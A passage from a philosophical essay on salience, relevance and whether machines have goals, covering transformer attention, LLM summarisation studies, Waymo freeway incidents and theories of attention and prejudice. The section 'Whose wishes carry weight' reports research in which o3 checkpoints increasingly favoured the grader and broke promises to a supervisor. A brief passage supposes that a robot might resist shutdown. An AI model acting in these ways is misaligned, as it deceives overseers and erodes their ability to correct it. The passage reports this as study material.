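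Kiefer grants that every physical system fluctuates a little, including computers, but claims that a computer's fluctuations do not combine into an agent at the scale at which people find the system intelligent. This is plausible for ordinary chips, but it does not explain why an action that grows out of fluctuations should matter more to an agent than one that results from a calculation. A roulette wheel also turns tiny physical differences into a visible result, but that result does not matter to the wheel.

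### Origin and present role

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a state is a desire because of the role it plays. On this view, wanting water means being disposed to notice signs of it, to try the other branch when the first is dry, and to give up other things to get it. The duplicate that lightning made has all these dispositions, so she wants water. Likewise, if a designer's goal has come to play the same role in a machine, the machine has that goal. People do not usually disown an ambition either when they learn that a teacher gave it to them.

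Selection and self-maintenance seem able to explain how the first goals arose, before there was anyone to assign them, but that does not mean every later goal must arise the same way.

The reply has a problem, because we cannot tell from present dispositions alone when something has gone wrong. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even its own legs. If its goals are whatever its behaviour now works toward, catching its legs is one of them. To call this a malfunction, we need some standard, such as what selection favoured, what keeps the frog alive, or what frogs normally do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some functionalists define mental states by their normal role, partly to allow for such cases.

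A thermostat cannot give up anything else for warmth, so it plays only a small part of the role that wanting water plays in the walker. A functionalist can therefore deny that it wants anything. The grid's control centre is harder to exclude, because a more advanced version could weigh cost against the risk of a blackout and change its plans when one failed. Anyone who is sure that a blackout would not matter even to this version needs a condition beyond functional role.

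### Machines with bodies at risk

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose building robots that can be harmed. These robots would have soft bodies full of sensors instead of protective armour, and would have to keep their internal conditions within safe limits. A sharp edge or a failing battery would then affect whether a robot could keep operating, and Man and Damasio hope that its responses to such things could guide its behaviour as feelings guide an animal's.

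With Hartmut Neven, they tested part of the idea in software in 2022. They trained a neural network to recognise images such as handwritten digits, and designed it so that the digits could speed up or slow down learning in its own artificial neurons. The network had to recognise the digits correctly to protect its ability to learn. When the researchers kept changing which label went with which image, it adapted better than an ordinary network, and its advantage was greatest when the changes were fastest. Vulnerability can evidently help a machine learn. But the researchers had decided which digits would harm the network, so the experiment leaves open whether the harm mattered to it.

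A soft robot could have something like Di Paolo's adaptivity, since it could detect that damage was building up and retreat in time. It would still fail Nave's test unless it also rebuilt its own parts, because an intact robot left idle would not fall apart as a starved bacterium does. A functionalist would not require the robot to rebuild itself, but would ask whether the risk of damage shaped what it detected, learned and would give up. An experimenter could measure that by offering it rewards for going near something sharp.

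If the robot came to protect itself in this way, it might also resist being switched off. Kiefer recognises that AI with real motivation could be self-interested, but he thinks people could at least try to teach it good values, which makes sense only if it is capable of valuing things.

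## What trained AI systems treat as important

Language models and driverless cars have no metabolism and do not rebuild their own parts, but both have to sort relevant information from irrelevant on a large scale. Their performance is therefore a test of whether an agent needs a living body to be good at telling what is relevant. If it does, these systems should be bad at it.

### How a transformer weights its inputs

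A language model is a program that has learned to predict text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Engineers call the transformer's central operation attention, though it is less like human attention than the name suggests.

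From the representation at each position, the model computes three more lists: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information that position could use, the key describes what kind of information it offers, and the value is the information itself. The model compares the query at position i with the key at every position j it can draw on. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the values:

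wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

To get qᵢ·kⱼ, the model multiplies each number in the query by the matching number in the key and adds the products. The query and key each contain d numbers, and dividing by √d stops longer queries and keys from producing more extreme weights.

Suppose the text so far is "She drank cold", which is three tokens, and the model has to predict the fourth. It updates its representation at "cold" by drawing on all three positions. Say d is 4 and the query at "cold" scores 0 against the key of "She", 4 against "drank" and 2 against "cold" itself. Dividing by √4 gives 0, 2 and 1, and the formula turns these into weights of about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the first number in each value is −2 for "She", 3 for "drank" and 1 for "cold", the first number of the output is about 2.06, most of which comes from "drank". The representation at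 "cold" now includes the information that someone is drinking, which makes "water" more likely than "weather" as the next word.

The weight of 0.67 sets how much one position takes from "drank" in a single step, so it doesn't measure how important "drank" is to the model overall. A large model repeats this step in dozens of layers, usually with many separate sets of weights in each, and the sets often differ. A token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value is close to zero. Many models put a large share of the weight on the first token of a text, whatever it is. After the first layer, each position also contains information from other positions, so a weight on "drank" is partly a weight on "She".

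Training determines which weights the model computes. In the first stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a huge collection of text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the surprisal of the token that actually comes next. If that token is "water", raising its probability from 1/8 to 1/4 reduces the surprisal from 3 bits to 2. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, a grader (often another program) scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The weights therefore reflect whatever helped to predict text and produce high-scoring outputs, and researchers have to look at what a model does to learn what it treats as important.

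### What survives in ten words

Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, asked models to summarise the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. A model limited to ten words presumably keeps what it ranks highest, so the order in which information drops out as the summaries get shorter reveals its ranking. They tested 13 models on 200 abstracts of medical trials, 185 literature reviews from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. People rarely summarise most of these kinds of text, so the models were unlikely to have learned ready-made answers.

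For each kind of document, the researchers wrote between 10 and 21 questions that such texts usually answer, such as what treatment a trial tested. They split each document's full answer to a question into separate claims and measured what share of those claims a summary supported. For medical trials, the subject of the study and the condition being treated appeared even in ten-word summaries. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more.

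When a model repeated the task, it ranked the questions in almost the same order. The average correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. But summaries made from randomly chosen text scored 0.92, presumably because some answers are so short, or come up so often in a document, that almost any excerpt will include them. Agreement on individual claims is better evidence of consistency. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, repeated runs of the same model agreed at about 0.75 to 0.80 on which claims to include. Different models also made broadly compatible choices, and models from the same family did not reliably agree more than models from different families.

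The models were poor at reporting these priorities. When the researchers asked them to rate each question's importance from 1 to 5, the ratings varied from run to run, with an average correlation of 0.45. The ratings matched the models' own summaries only weakly, at 0.33. The best model on this measure, GPT-4o-mini, reached only 0.56.

Eighteen experts, including physicians and astrophysicists, rated the same questions. Their ratings correlated with the models' summaries at 0.24 on average, hardly better than the 0.22 for randomly chosen text. The experts' ratings correlated with one another at 0.60 on average for meetings but only 0.16 for astrophysics. They were unanimous on some questions, though. For example, all three physicians gave a trial's significant statistical results the top rating of 5, because they read trials to learn these results. In the paper's example, the model rated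 these results 4.0 when asked, but its summaries gave them a weight equivalent to 2.5.

One reason for the mismatch may be that a general request for a summary does not specify a reader. A physician and a patient would want different things from a summary of the same trial, and Trienes and colleagues advise users to tell a model what to prioritise. The experts also only reported what they thought was important, and they might have chosen differently if they had written summaries themselves. People can misreport their priorities, as did the cocaine users who insisted they had pressed both buttons equally. The gap between the models' ratings and their summaries is therefore weak evidence that the models lack something people have. Stronger models had a smaller gap, and the newest models in the study date from 2024.

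### Ten facts about a city

Summarising a finished text avoids much of the frame problem, since somebody has already decided what to include. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test models on the problem more directly. The model plays a city guide and receives ten facts, including that a car has broken down in the street, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, trains are running late and the mimosa is in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to say which facts affect the route, which it can ignore, and which way to go.

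It then learns that the path near the café is closed and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards. This is the best part of the design, because it changes what is relevant. The late trains, which don't affect a walk to the library, matter for the museum trip.

Each of 13 models answered five times without seeing any examples, and GPT-4o marked the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The small open models scored between 0 and 28.

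These scores are evidence that the larger models of early 2025 could sort a short list and revise their choices. They are not good evidence about the frame problem, because Oka had already reduced the city to ten facts, few enough to consider one by one. The test also used a single scenario and no human judges, and GPT-4o scored all the answers, including its own. Oka acknowledges that the scoring needs checking against human ratings.

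### Dracula's victims

A harder task is to find the information relevant to a question in hundreds of documents. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) presents R3Con, a procedure for this based on Vervaeke's theory of relevance realization. R3Con uses two main ideas from the theory: what is relevant depends on the task, and an agent should keep revising its view of what is relevant as it learns more.

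One example of the procedure uses *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper reports. The task is to count the people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. One newspaper describes an unidentified body tied to the helm of a ship. The link to Dracula becomes clear only when a reader connects this report with the ship's log, where the captain plans to tie his hands to the wheel and the crew report a tall, thin, pale stranger on board.

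In R3Con, a language model first writes a note on what each document contributes to the question. It then writes a new note on each document, using the first notes on all the others. Next, it designs a table or other structure to suit the question, fills it in from the documents, and works out an answer. In an example about Dracula's victims, the first note on the ship's log records that the captain expects to die, and the second records that he died at the helm. R3Con identified all 13 victims, while none of nine rival methods connected all the deaths on the ship with Dracula.

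R3Con answered 70.64% of questions correctly on CorpusQA, a test whose questions each require information from a large collection of documents. The best of its nine rivals answered 50.76% correctly. On Loong, a second test, the figures were 37.43% and 29.01%. Leaving out the notes lowered R3Con's scores on the two tests by 18.06 and 13.47 percentage points, and leaving out the structure lowered them by 7.42 and 4.46.

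Theologitis and colleagues report that using one round instead of the usual two lowers accuracy only slightly. In a single round, the model writes each note without knowing what any other document contains. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from reading each document with the question in mind, although the example of the captain's death shows that a second round sometimes helps. Stronger models may not need the procedure at all. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running Claude Sonnet 5, scored 70% on CorpusQA when given only the question and a folder of documents, though it cost 3.7 times as much.

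These results count against the argument by Jaeger, Vervaeke and colleagues that algorithms cannot solve the problem of relevance. They could reply that people wrote the questions and designed the procedure, which is true, but the program found many of the passages that mattered without being told which ones they were.

### Whose wishes carry weight

Training can also change whose preferences influence a model's behaviour. During reinforcement learning, the grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a model that aims for a high score usually behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by making models believe that the grader rewarded something different from what either the developers or the users wanted.

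The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, in which the grader prefers (for example) single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. Both kinds of mark work equally well in the code, so the choice makes no difference to the program. The researchers then measured

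grader gap = rate of single marks when the grader prefers them − rate of single marks when users prefer them

If the first copy used single marks 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. Teaching the model only the grader's preference would not have been enough, because the model might have generalised that preference to users.

They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The versions differed much less when the conflict was between two of those three, so it is unlikely that later versions had simply become more responsive to everything they read. The trend was weaker on some sets of tasks,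 and the researchers do not know why.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 24% of the time when it had learned the opposite. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. The late version was more honest than the early one only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a good score on an honesty test may reveal little about how such a model behaves when it expects a different grader, or none.

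The people who had earned money for finding red shapes kept noticing red after the payments stopped, which looks like a habit. The late version of o3 instead changed its behaviour according to what it believed the grader wanted, which is closer to having the grader's approval as a goal. The method does not show whether the model pursued that approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both.

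The finding also complicates the claim that people outside a machine supply its goals. OpenAI chose the rewards, but as a side effect of training, the model gave increasing weight to the grader's wishes, which conflicted with what its developers wanted.

### Cones on the freeway

Finding what is relevant may be harder in physical surroundings than in text, which is what language models mainly work with. People who doubt that machines can do it have often pointed to driverless cars that stall in traffic. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* describes the anger of San Francisco officials when Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles.

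Waymo's record since then makes it hard to treat such cases as proof. The company says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out that this comparison covers only city streets and includes an adjustment for unreported crashes.

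An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found similar results over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The second reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was less data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The cars could hardly have achieved this overall record without usually responding to what mattered on the road.

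Waymo's self-driving cars have had persistent trouble with freeway construction zones. On 18 May 2026, seven of them in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. In a filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, the car may have recognised the zone but ranked it too low. The company updated all 3,871 affected cars to recognise such zones better, rank them higher against other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one.

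The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on a Bay Area freeway. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The company then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said that the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

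Other companies share this difficulty with Waymo. In July, the head of the US regulator wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency workers. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that some had failed to recognise flares, smoke and traffic cones. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says that such cars make sophisticated judgements about what is on the road but often cannot "understand context".

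The crash figures and the suspension are compatible. Most driving involves the same few hazards, and a car that never gets drunk or sleepy has a large advantage in handling them. A line of patrol cars holding back traffic is rare, but most people would understand it the first time they saw it. Lormand's fallible rankings have the same weakness in unfamiliar situations. The freeway incidents are good evidence that these cars still miss some things people find obvious, but not that machines in general cannot find what is relevant.

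These systems weigh information effectively with no body of their own to keep alive, so a living body is not necessary for that. A defender of the living-body view could still say that people supplied the standards in all these cases, and may well be right about that. Language models learned from text by writers who get thirsty and fear death, and Waymo's engineers decided how a construction zone should rank against other hazards.

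The competence of self-driving cars doesn't show whether anything matters to them. If a car misjudges a construction zone, workers could die. An update that made the cars stop every time would make the workers safer, but we would know no more about whether the workers' safety mattered to the cars.

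## Salience as a pull on attention or as a judgement that something matters

Waymo's engineers could change how its cars ranked construction zones by updating the software, and blaming the cars for the old ranking would make little sense. But people blame one another for what they fail to notice. A guest who talks all through dinner without noticing that his host is close to tears has done something wrong, even though he never decided to ignore her. Blaming him would be odd if salience were just something that happened to him.

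### A command to attend

According to the philosopher Sebastian Watzl, paying attention means putting the current contents of one's mind in order of priority. A priority map in the brain ranks places in view, but Watzl's ordering also includes thoughts, feelings and memories. The walker at the fork might have the sight of the green plants at the top, her thirst just below it, and a tune stuck in her head near the bottom.

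On this account, a salient experience carries a command to give something higher priority. Archer, in *Salience and what matters*, quotes Watzl's wording of the command: "put x on top of a priority structure!" The walker need not obey. When the red jacket catches her eye, she may manage to keep looking at the plants, but she still feels the pull.

In *The Rationality of Salience*, Watzl explains why he thinks of this pull as a command rather than as information. Someone bothered by a fly usually just finds that it keeps drawing her attention. If the salient fly seemed to offer a reason for attending to it, she could reflect on her experience and conclude that there appeared to be such a reason, but people don't usually conclude this.

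In *The Ethics of Attention*, Watzl suggests that if you knew only what a stranger focuses on, what tends to grab her attention and what never does, you could make good guesses about her values and what she cares about. He argues that philosophers should therefore study the norms for attention as seriously as the norms for belief.

### Blame for not noticing

Archer describes three people who overlook something they should have noticed. One listens to a political speech he strongly agrees with and misses an obvious fallacy in its main argument. Another is so taken with her blind date's looks that she doesn't notice how rude he is to the waiter. A third asks her boss for a favour without noticing that the boss is in a terrible mood. We would call the first irrational, the second shallow and the third imprudent, even though none of them noticed the problem and then dismissed it.

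Nobody can decide to find a fallacy salient as they can decide to raise an arm. Watzl calls salience a "passive force" for this reason, and Archer agrees that it is not under direct voluntary control. But if people had no more control over salience than over their heartbeat, the listener would be unlucky and not at fault. On what Archer calls the minimal account, something is salient to a person just to the extent that it draws their attention. This accurately describes how the walker sees the jacket, but it does not explain why the listener is to blame.

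One explanation is that people have indirect control over what they notice. The philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that people shape their moral vision through countless small choices about where to direct their attention. The philosopher Thomas Pink similarly says that a listener is responsible for missing a fallacy only if he could have avoided missing it, for example by taking more care or practising beforehand.

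Archer accepts that we sometimes blame people in this way. For example, if a man's first thought in an argument is to punch someone, we may criticise him for watching so many violent films. But she thinks we also blame the listener for missing the fallacy, not only for failing to practise.

If two listeners have the same training and make the same effort, but one misses fallacies at random and the other misses them only in speeches he agrees with, the second seems more at fault. Pink could reply that the second listener should have taken extra care with speeches he likes. But that care would be a way of managing his bias, and the bias already seems to be a fault.

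Archer thinks belief is a better model. You can't believe that it is raining just by deciding to, yet other people can reasonably call your beliefs careless or absurd, because a belief is your own answer to the question of what is true. She calls this evaluative control. She argues that in her three cases, what a person finds salient is likewise their own answer to the question of what matters.

### From a passing judgement to an outlook

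Archer calls the simplest version of this idea the naive constitutive view. On this view, the date's looks are salient because they command the woman's attention in virtue of her judging, at that moment, that they matter. She need not put the judgement into words, and it applies only to the situation she is in. Someone at a party can find an acquaintance who is speaking more salient than his silent partner without thinking that the acquaintance matters more in general.

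This view explains how the woman can be directly at fault, since she has made a bad judgement and could correct it. But it covers only a single moment. If she hardly ever cares about looks and was dazzled for one evening, most people would think less badly of her, so how much she is to blame seems to depend on whether the lapse is in character.

The separate states view allows for this. Archer attributes a version of it to Angela Smith, who argued in 2005 that what we notice and neglect reflects what we care about or regard as important. On this view, salience is only a pull on attention, but a long-standing evaluation both causes the pull and provides a reason for it. Smith contrasts this with feeling sick before giving a talk. A speaker's belief that the talk is important may cause his nausea, but it makes no sense to ask him to justify feeling sick, whereas it does make sense to ask the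 woman to justify noticing only her date's looks.

Archer objects that this misplaces the fault. If salience is only a result of the woman's general attitude to looks, then her behaviour that evening is evidence that she is shallow, whereas Archer thinks we are criticising her for being shallow that evening. Ordinary criticism is weak evidence for this distinction, because "How could you not notice?" could express either complaint. A defender of Smith could also say that noticing is open to direct criticism because it depends on reasons.

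Archer's stronger objection is that long-standing evaluations are too vague to settle how much something matters in a particular situation. A man who values his partner and his job has no stored ranking of how much her tired expression should count against tomorrow's deadline. The philosopher David Wiggins, whom Archer quotes, compares this kind of judgement to a lead ruler described by Aristotle, which builders could bend to fit the shape of a stone.

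On Archer's own account, the sophisticated constitutive view, a person brings a loosely specified outlook to each situation, and it becomes definite only there. The result is a present evaluation of how much each part of the situation matters, and this evaluation makes some parts more salient than others. It is the person's own doing, as on the naive view, and it also expresses their character. The walker values both water and safety before she reaches the fork, but she settles how a faint line of plants compares with a dark cloud only when she sees them both.

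Failures to notice are harder for this view, because a listener who misses a fallacy may have made no judgement about it. Archer counts the missing judgement as the fault. The listener's outlook can explain why it is missing, since he cares more about the conclusion than about whether the argument supports it. Other omissions are innocent or even admirable. Archer imagines someone so struck by an acquaintance's warmth that he doesn't notice the acquaintance's wealth, which everyone else is thinking about.

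### A fire alarm and unwashed hands

Something can be salient to a person who is sure it doesn't matter. Archer takes one example from Watzl, of a fire alarm that captures your attention even though you know it's only a test. Her other example is a parent with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who has what psychiatrists call good insight. Their child is talking about the school day, and the parent judges that nothing matters more at that moment. But the parent can't follow the story because of the thought that they last washed their hands half an hour ago.

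The minimal account and the separate states view handle these cases easily, because both treat salience as a pull on attention, whatever its cause. Archer could allow two senses of "salience", a thin one for anything that stands out and a richer one for what stands out because the person judges that it matters. Or she could deny that these cases involve salience in the proper sense.

She sketches the second option without endorsing it. She suggests that the alarm enforces attention rather than calling for it, since almost anyone who can hear would have to attend to it. She offers three readings of the OCD case. The parent may judge both that the unwashed hands matter and that they don't, may swing between the two judgements, or may find that the hands stand out without judging that they matter.

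The distinction between calling for attention and enforcing it is too weak to show that salience has a single sense. Suppose the alarm is two buildings away and barely audible. You could ignore it with a little effort, but it still draws your attention, even though you know it is a test. The people who had once been paid for finding red shapes were in a similar position, since red hardly forced their attention and they had no reason to think it still mattered. Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* describes a more everyday case, in which a committed feminist keeps noticing other women's appearance although she believes it is irrelevant.

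Salience therefore seems better understood in two senses. In general it is a pull on attention, and in some cases the pull is also a judgement that something matters. This fits addiction and psychosis, where the pull can be very strong without being a good guide to what matters.

It is hard to tell how often salience involves a judgement that something matters, rather than only a pull on attention. Archer says that the woman on the date can change what is salient to her by reconsidering what matters. Watzl describes salience as the output of a largely separate system, which responds to a person's current task and past rewards but not to a deliberate assessment of what deserves attention. For example, deciding that a pop-up window is worthless doesn't make it less salient. Lasting changes in salience usually take many repetitions, as when people learn to see fine differences.

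If Watzl is right, good looks might keep drawing the woman's attention for months after she sincerely stopped thinking they mattered. It would be harsh to insist that she still judged them important. Archer's view is most convincing when a change of mind immediately changes what stands out, as when the listener learns that the speaker is lying and then notices every gap in the argument.

### Whether to trust what stands out

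Judging people by what they notice doesn't settle whether they should attend to what is salient to them. Watzl argues that it is rational, in general, to attend to something just because it is salient. More exactly, a person is entitled to give more attention to whatever is more salient to her, as long as she has no reasons to the contrary and no distorting factors are present. Yet salience has a poor reputation, because psychologists list it among the causes of biased choices and advertisers use it to get people to read things they have no reason to read.

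He compares this with perception. Most people think it is reasonable to believe what you seem to see unless you have grounds for doubt, even though illusions exist. Salience entitles you only to attend to something, so while it can be rational to look at the brightest packet on a shelf, that does not make it rational to buy it.

Watzl's first argument applies the regress from the frame problem to attention. If the walker had to attend only to what she had most reason to attend to, she would first have to consider her reasons, and that already takes attention. So some automatic system has to set her attention by default, and the system she has is salience.

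This might show only that she has an excuse for relying on salience, as a person with a faulty map has an excuse for getting lost. Watzl replies that all her decisions depend on this system, so if she is not entitled to use it, she is not entitled to do anything. But the regress argument would support any default. A creature whose attention moved at random would also escape the regress, even though it would probably starve.

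Watzl's second argument concerns how salience feels. His young son washes his hands when Watzl tells him to, but probably wouldn't if a friend did, because the boy accepts his father's authority on the subject. People likewise tend to follow the commands of salience without looking for a further reason, so Watzl concludes that they implicitly accept the authority of their current situation over their attention. Following those commands makes sense from their own point of view. But people can accept an authority that doesn't deserve it, and Watzl recognises that he also has to show that this one does.

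He relies on the evolutionary function of the salience system for that. He proposes that such systems spread because, when the agent was not controlling her attention, they guided it to where it best served her interests. These include her biological and social needs, desires and preferences.

According to the evidence, things tend to be salient when they are surprising, bear on the current task, or have brought rewards before. Such things are often worth noticing. An explosion or a crying child may distract you from your work, but you usually need to know about it. Salience seems useless in the laboratory because experimenters deliberately separate it from the task, just as they design illusions to make perception fail.

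On this account, importance is the standard for salience. The system works properly when the most salient thing is the one the agent would benefit most from attending to. "Aberrant" salience can therefore be defined without relying on how significant things seem to the patient.

It is less clear that natural selection could produce a system with such a broad function. The imaginary kimu loved red sunrises, but selection favoured that love because it kept them away from predators. A salience system might likewise serve a person's desires only where doing so helped her ancestors to reproduce. Johnson, in *(At)tending to Your Needs*, proposes the narrower function of directing mental resources to meet an individual's needs. Selection can more easily explain this function, but it gives less support to a walker who keeps noticing old boundary stones because she loves local history.

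Watzl also admits that he only outlines the step from a system's function to what is rational for the person. His conclusion holds only where nothing distorts the system, and he notes that salience often misleads because somebody, such as a company that profits from people's attention, has designed it to. In his view, the company is exploiting a rational ability against its users, rather than treating them as irrational. Someone scrolling through a feed built to hold her attention therefore has a much weaker entitlement to follow what stands out than the walker on the hillside.

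### True beliefs with the wrong weights

Jessie Munton, a philosopher at Cambridge, has described a fault that can occur even when all of a person's beliefs are true. In one of her examples, Margaret has many true and reasonable beliefs about Muslims, but the unfavourable ones often come to mind and the favourable ones almost never do. Suppose she knows ten facts of each kind, and nine times out of ten the one she thinks of is unfavourable. If she mentions one fact in each of twenty conversations, about eighteen of her statements will be unfavourable, and anyone who checks them one by one will find no error.

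Margaret seems prejudiced, and in *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience* (2021) Munton argues that this pattern can be enough to make her so. Munton uses the term "salience structure" for the way a person's information is organised, with some of it easier to reach than the rest. On her account, people are prejudiced against a group when their salience structure is unduly organised around that category. They need not hold a hostile belief, feel any dislike or treat anyone badly.

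*Salience-Based Hinge Epistemology*, a paper by Johnson, explains that for Munton a salience structure depends on a person's task and surroundings as well as their habits of mind. She compares it to a map of the London Underground, on which some stations are a short journey away and others a long one. If a library stocks only novels by men, its readers will find those novels much easier to reach, whatever their attitudes.

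Every agent has to organise information unevenly, so doing so cannot be a fault in itself. Munton holds that a good structure is flexibly relevant, meaning that it makes information easy to reach when it bears on whatever the person is trying to do. Margaret's structure fails this standard because the unfavourable facts come to mind whether she is choosing a dentist or chatting about a neighbour's garden.

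The same standard applies to a kinder bias. In another of Munton's examples, the parents of Esther, an unexceptional child, know her good and bad points but mostly think of the good ones. This does little harm when they are talking to friends. But if a teacher asked what Esther found difficult and they could think of nothing, their affection would be keeping them from something they needed to know.

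Munton regards these faults as epistemic, that is, as faults in how well a person handles information. This is a minority position. *Epistemic Oughts of Attention* observes that the literature overwhelmingly describes norms for attention as moral or prudential. Munton's argument is good in Margaret's case, because someone who can't use half of what she knows when answering a question will tend to answer it badly, even if no one is hurt.

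Flexible relevance is not enough as a standard on its own. A mind cannot make every fact easy to reach for every possible task, just as an Underground map cannot put every station one stop away. A structure that suits some tasks will suit others less well, so choosing the best compromise also requires a way to decide which tasks matter most.

Munton's and Archer's accounts also differ on blame. If Margaret's associations come from years of news reports about terrorism, she may have done nothing wrong in acquiring them. Hear This Idea notes that Munton's broad view of prejudice makes it much less clear who is to blame. On Archer's view, Margaret is responsible to the extent that what stands out to her expresses her own judgement of what matters. Both could be right, because a way of organising information can be faulty even if no one is to blame for it.

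### Certainties that stay in the background

Some things are almost never salient because nobody doubts them. In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein compared such certainties to the hinges of a door, which must stay in place for the door to turn. His examples include that he has two hands and that a kettle on a gas flame will boil and not freeze. Philosophers now call these certainties hinge commitments, and think that people cannot support them with evidence because any evidence would be less certain than the commitment itself. If you doubted that you had hands, you would have no better reason to trust your eyes when you looked.

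Johnson proposes that hinge commitments work by limiting what can become salient. A message confirming what a person is already certain of gives them no information, so it never seems worth inquiring into that certainty or into anything incompatible with it. The walker takes it for granted that the hillside is real, so she can treat a line of plants as a sign of water without first ruling out that she is dreaming.

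A hinge combines the greatest certainty with very low salience in almost all circumstances. Johnson mentions a dead battery at the bottom of a drawer, which he never thinks about because it doesn't matter to him. The battery's presence is not a hinge, because he isn't at all sure it is there. A basketball fan may be sure that her team will win, but this isn't a hinge either, because it is salient enough that she talks about it all week and quotes statistics to prove it.

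This describes well how hinges operate, but it does not distinguish sensible hinges from others, and Johnson presents it as only part of an answer to that problem. A person might be just as certain that people of a particular class are never worth listening to, and think about it just as little. They would then rarely see evidence against this assumption as relevant, and would have no occasion to notice what they were missing. Munton would call their ignorance resilient, because it would persist even if the missing information became relevant, and she counts that as a fault.

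Johnson is less sure that one standard can apply to everybody. If all evaluation takes some commitments (hinges) for granted, nobody can assess every salience structure from a position free of them. Johnson thinks people with different hinges may be unable to settle their disagreement directly by reasoning, though they can at least admit that their own hinges have no rational support. This seems right for the most basic certainties but less convincing for contempt towards a class of people, since someone who has to work alongside them may well change their mind.

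What matters most to a person can also fade into the background in this way. Archer remarks that a partner may have a "hinge-like" place in someone's life and therefore be less salient than the day's work. A man who has not thought about his wife all afternoon may still stop what he is doing at once if the hospital calls. Johnson thinks this lack of salience helps explain how people take those they love for granted, and he suggests that they deliberately remind themselves of such commitments.

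## Whether having goals is enough or an agent must care

On the simple definition, information is important to an agent if it bears on one of the agent's goals. The man who drops everything when the hospital calls wants his wife to be well, so the call is important to him. The definition also fits the walker and her green plants. It fits less well when agents have a goal but don't seem to care about it, or care about something when there is nothing to achieve.

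The thermostat is the simplest problem case for the view that information is important to an agent if it bears on the agent's goals. On that view, a reading of 15 degrees is important to the thermostat, which most people find hard to believe.

People can be indifferent to their own goals too. Suppose a clerk has a target of 40 forms a day. His pay doesn't depend on it and nobody checks, but he works to it out of habit. If the software started to miscount his forms, he wouldn't care. The miscount would be important for meeting the target, but apparently not to him. If he stood to lose a bonus, it would be important to him as well, because he wants the money.

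Suppose a woman spends two hours every night looking for news of her former husband, and wishes she didn't. A new photograph of him bears directly on her search, but she would say that it doesn't matter who he is with.

The definition seems to count too much as important in these cases, but it can also count too little. For example, Nora's friend Tom has died, and she finds an old letter that falsely accuses him of theft. The person who wrote it is also dead, and nobody else has read it or ever will. There is no one to correct, but it matters to Nora that someone said this about Tom. A defender of the definition could say she has the goal of protecting his good name, since she would speak up for him if she had the chance, but here she has nothing left to bring about or prevent.

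### Adding conditions to the goal

One repair is to count only strong goals, measured by what the agent would give up for them. This excludes the thermostat, which gives up nothing for warmth, and the clerk, who would not skip lunch to meet the target. But the woman gives up two hours of sleep a night, so this measure would rank her former husband's photographs among the most important things in her life. It would also count a chess program's goal of winning as strong because the program will sacrifice its queen to win, even though it has no other use for the queen and so gives up nothing else of value.

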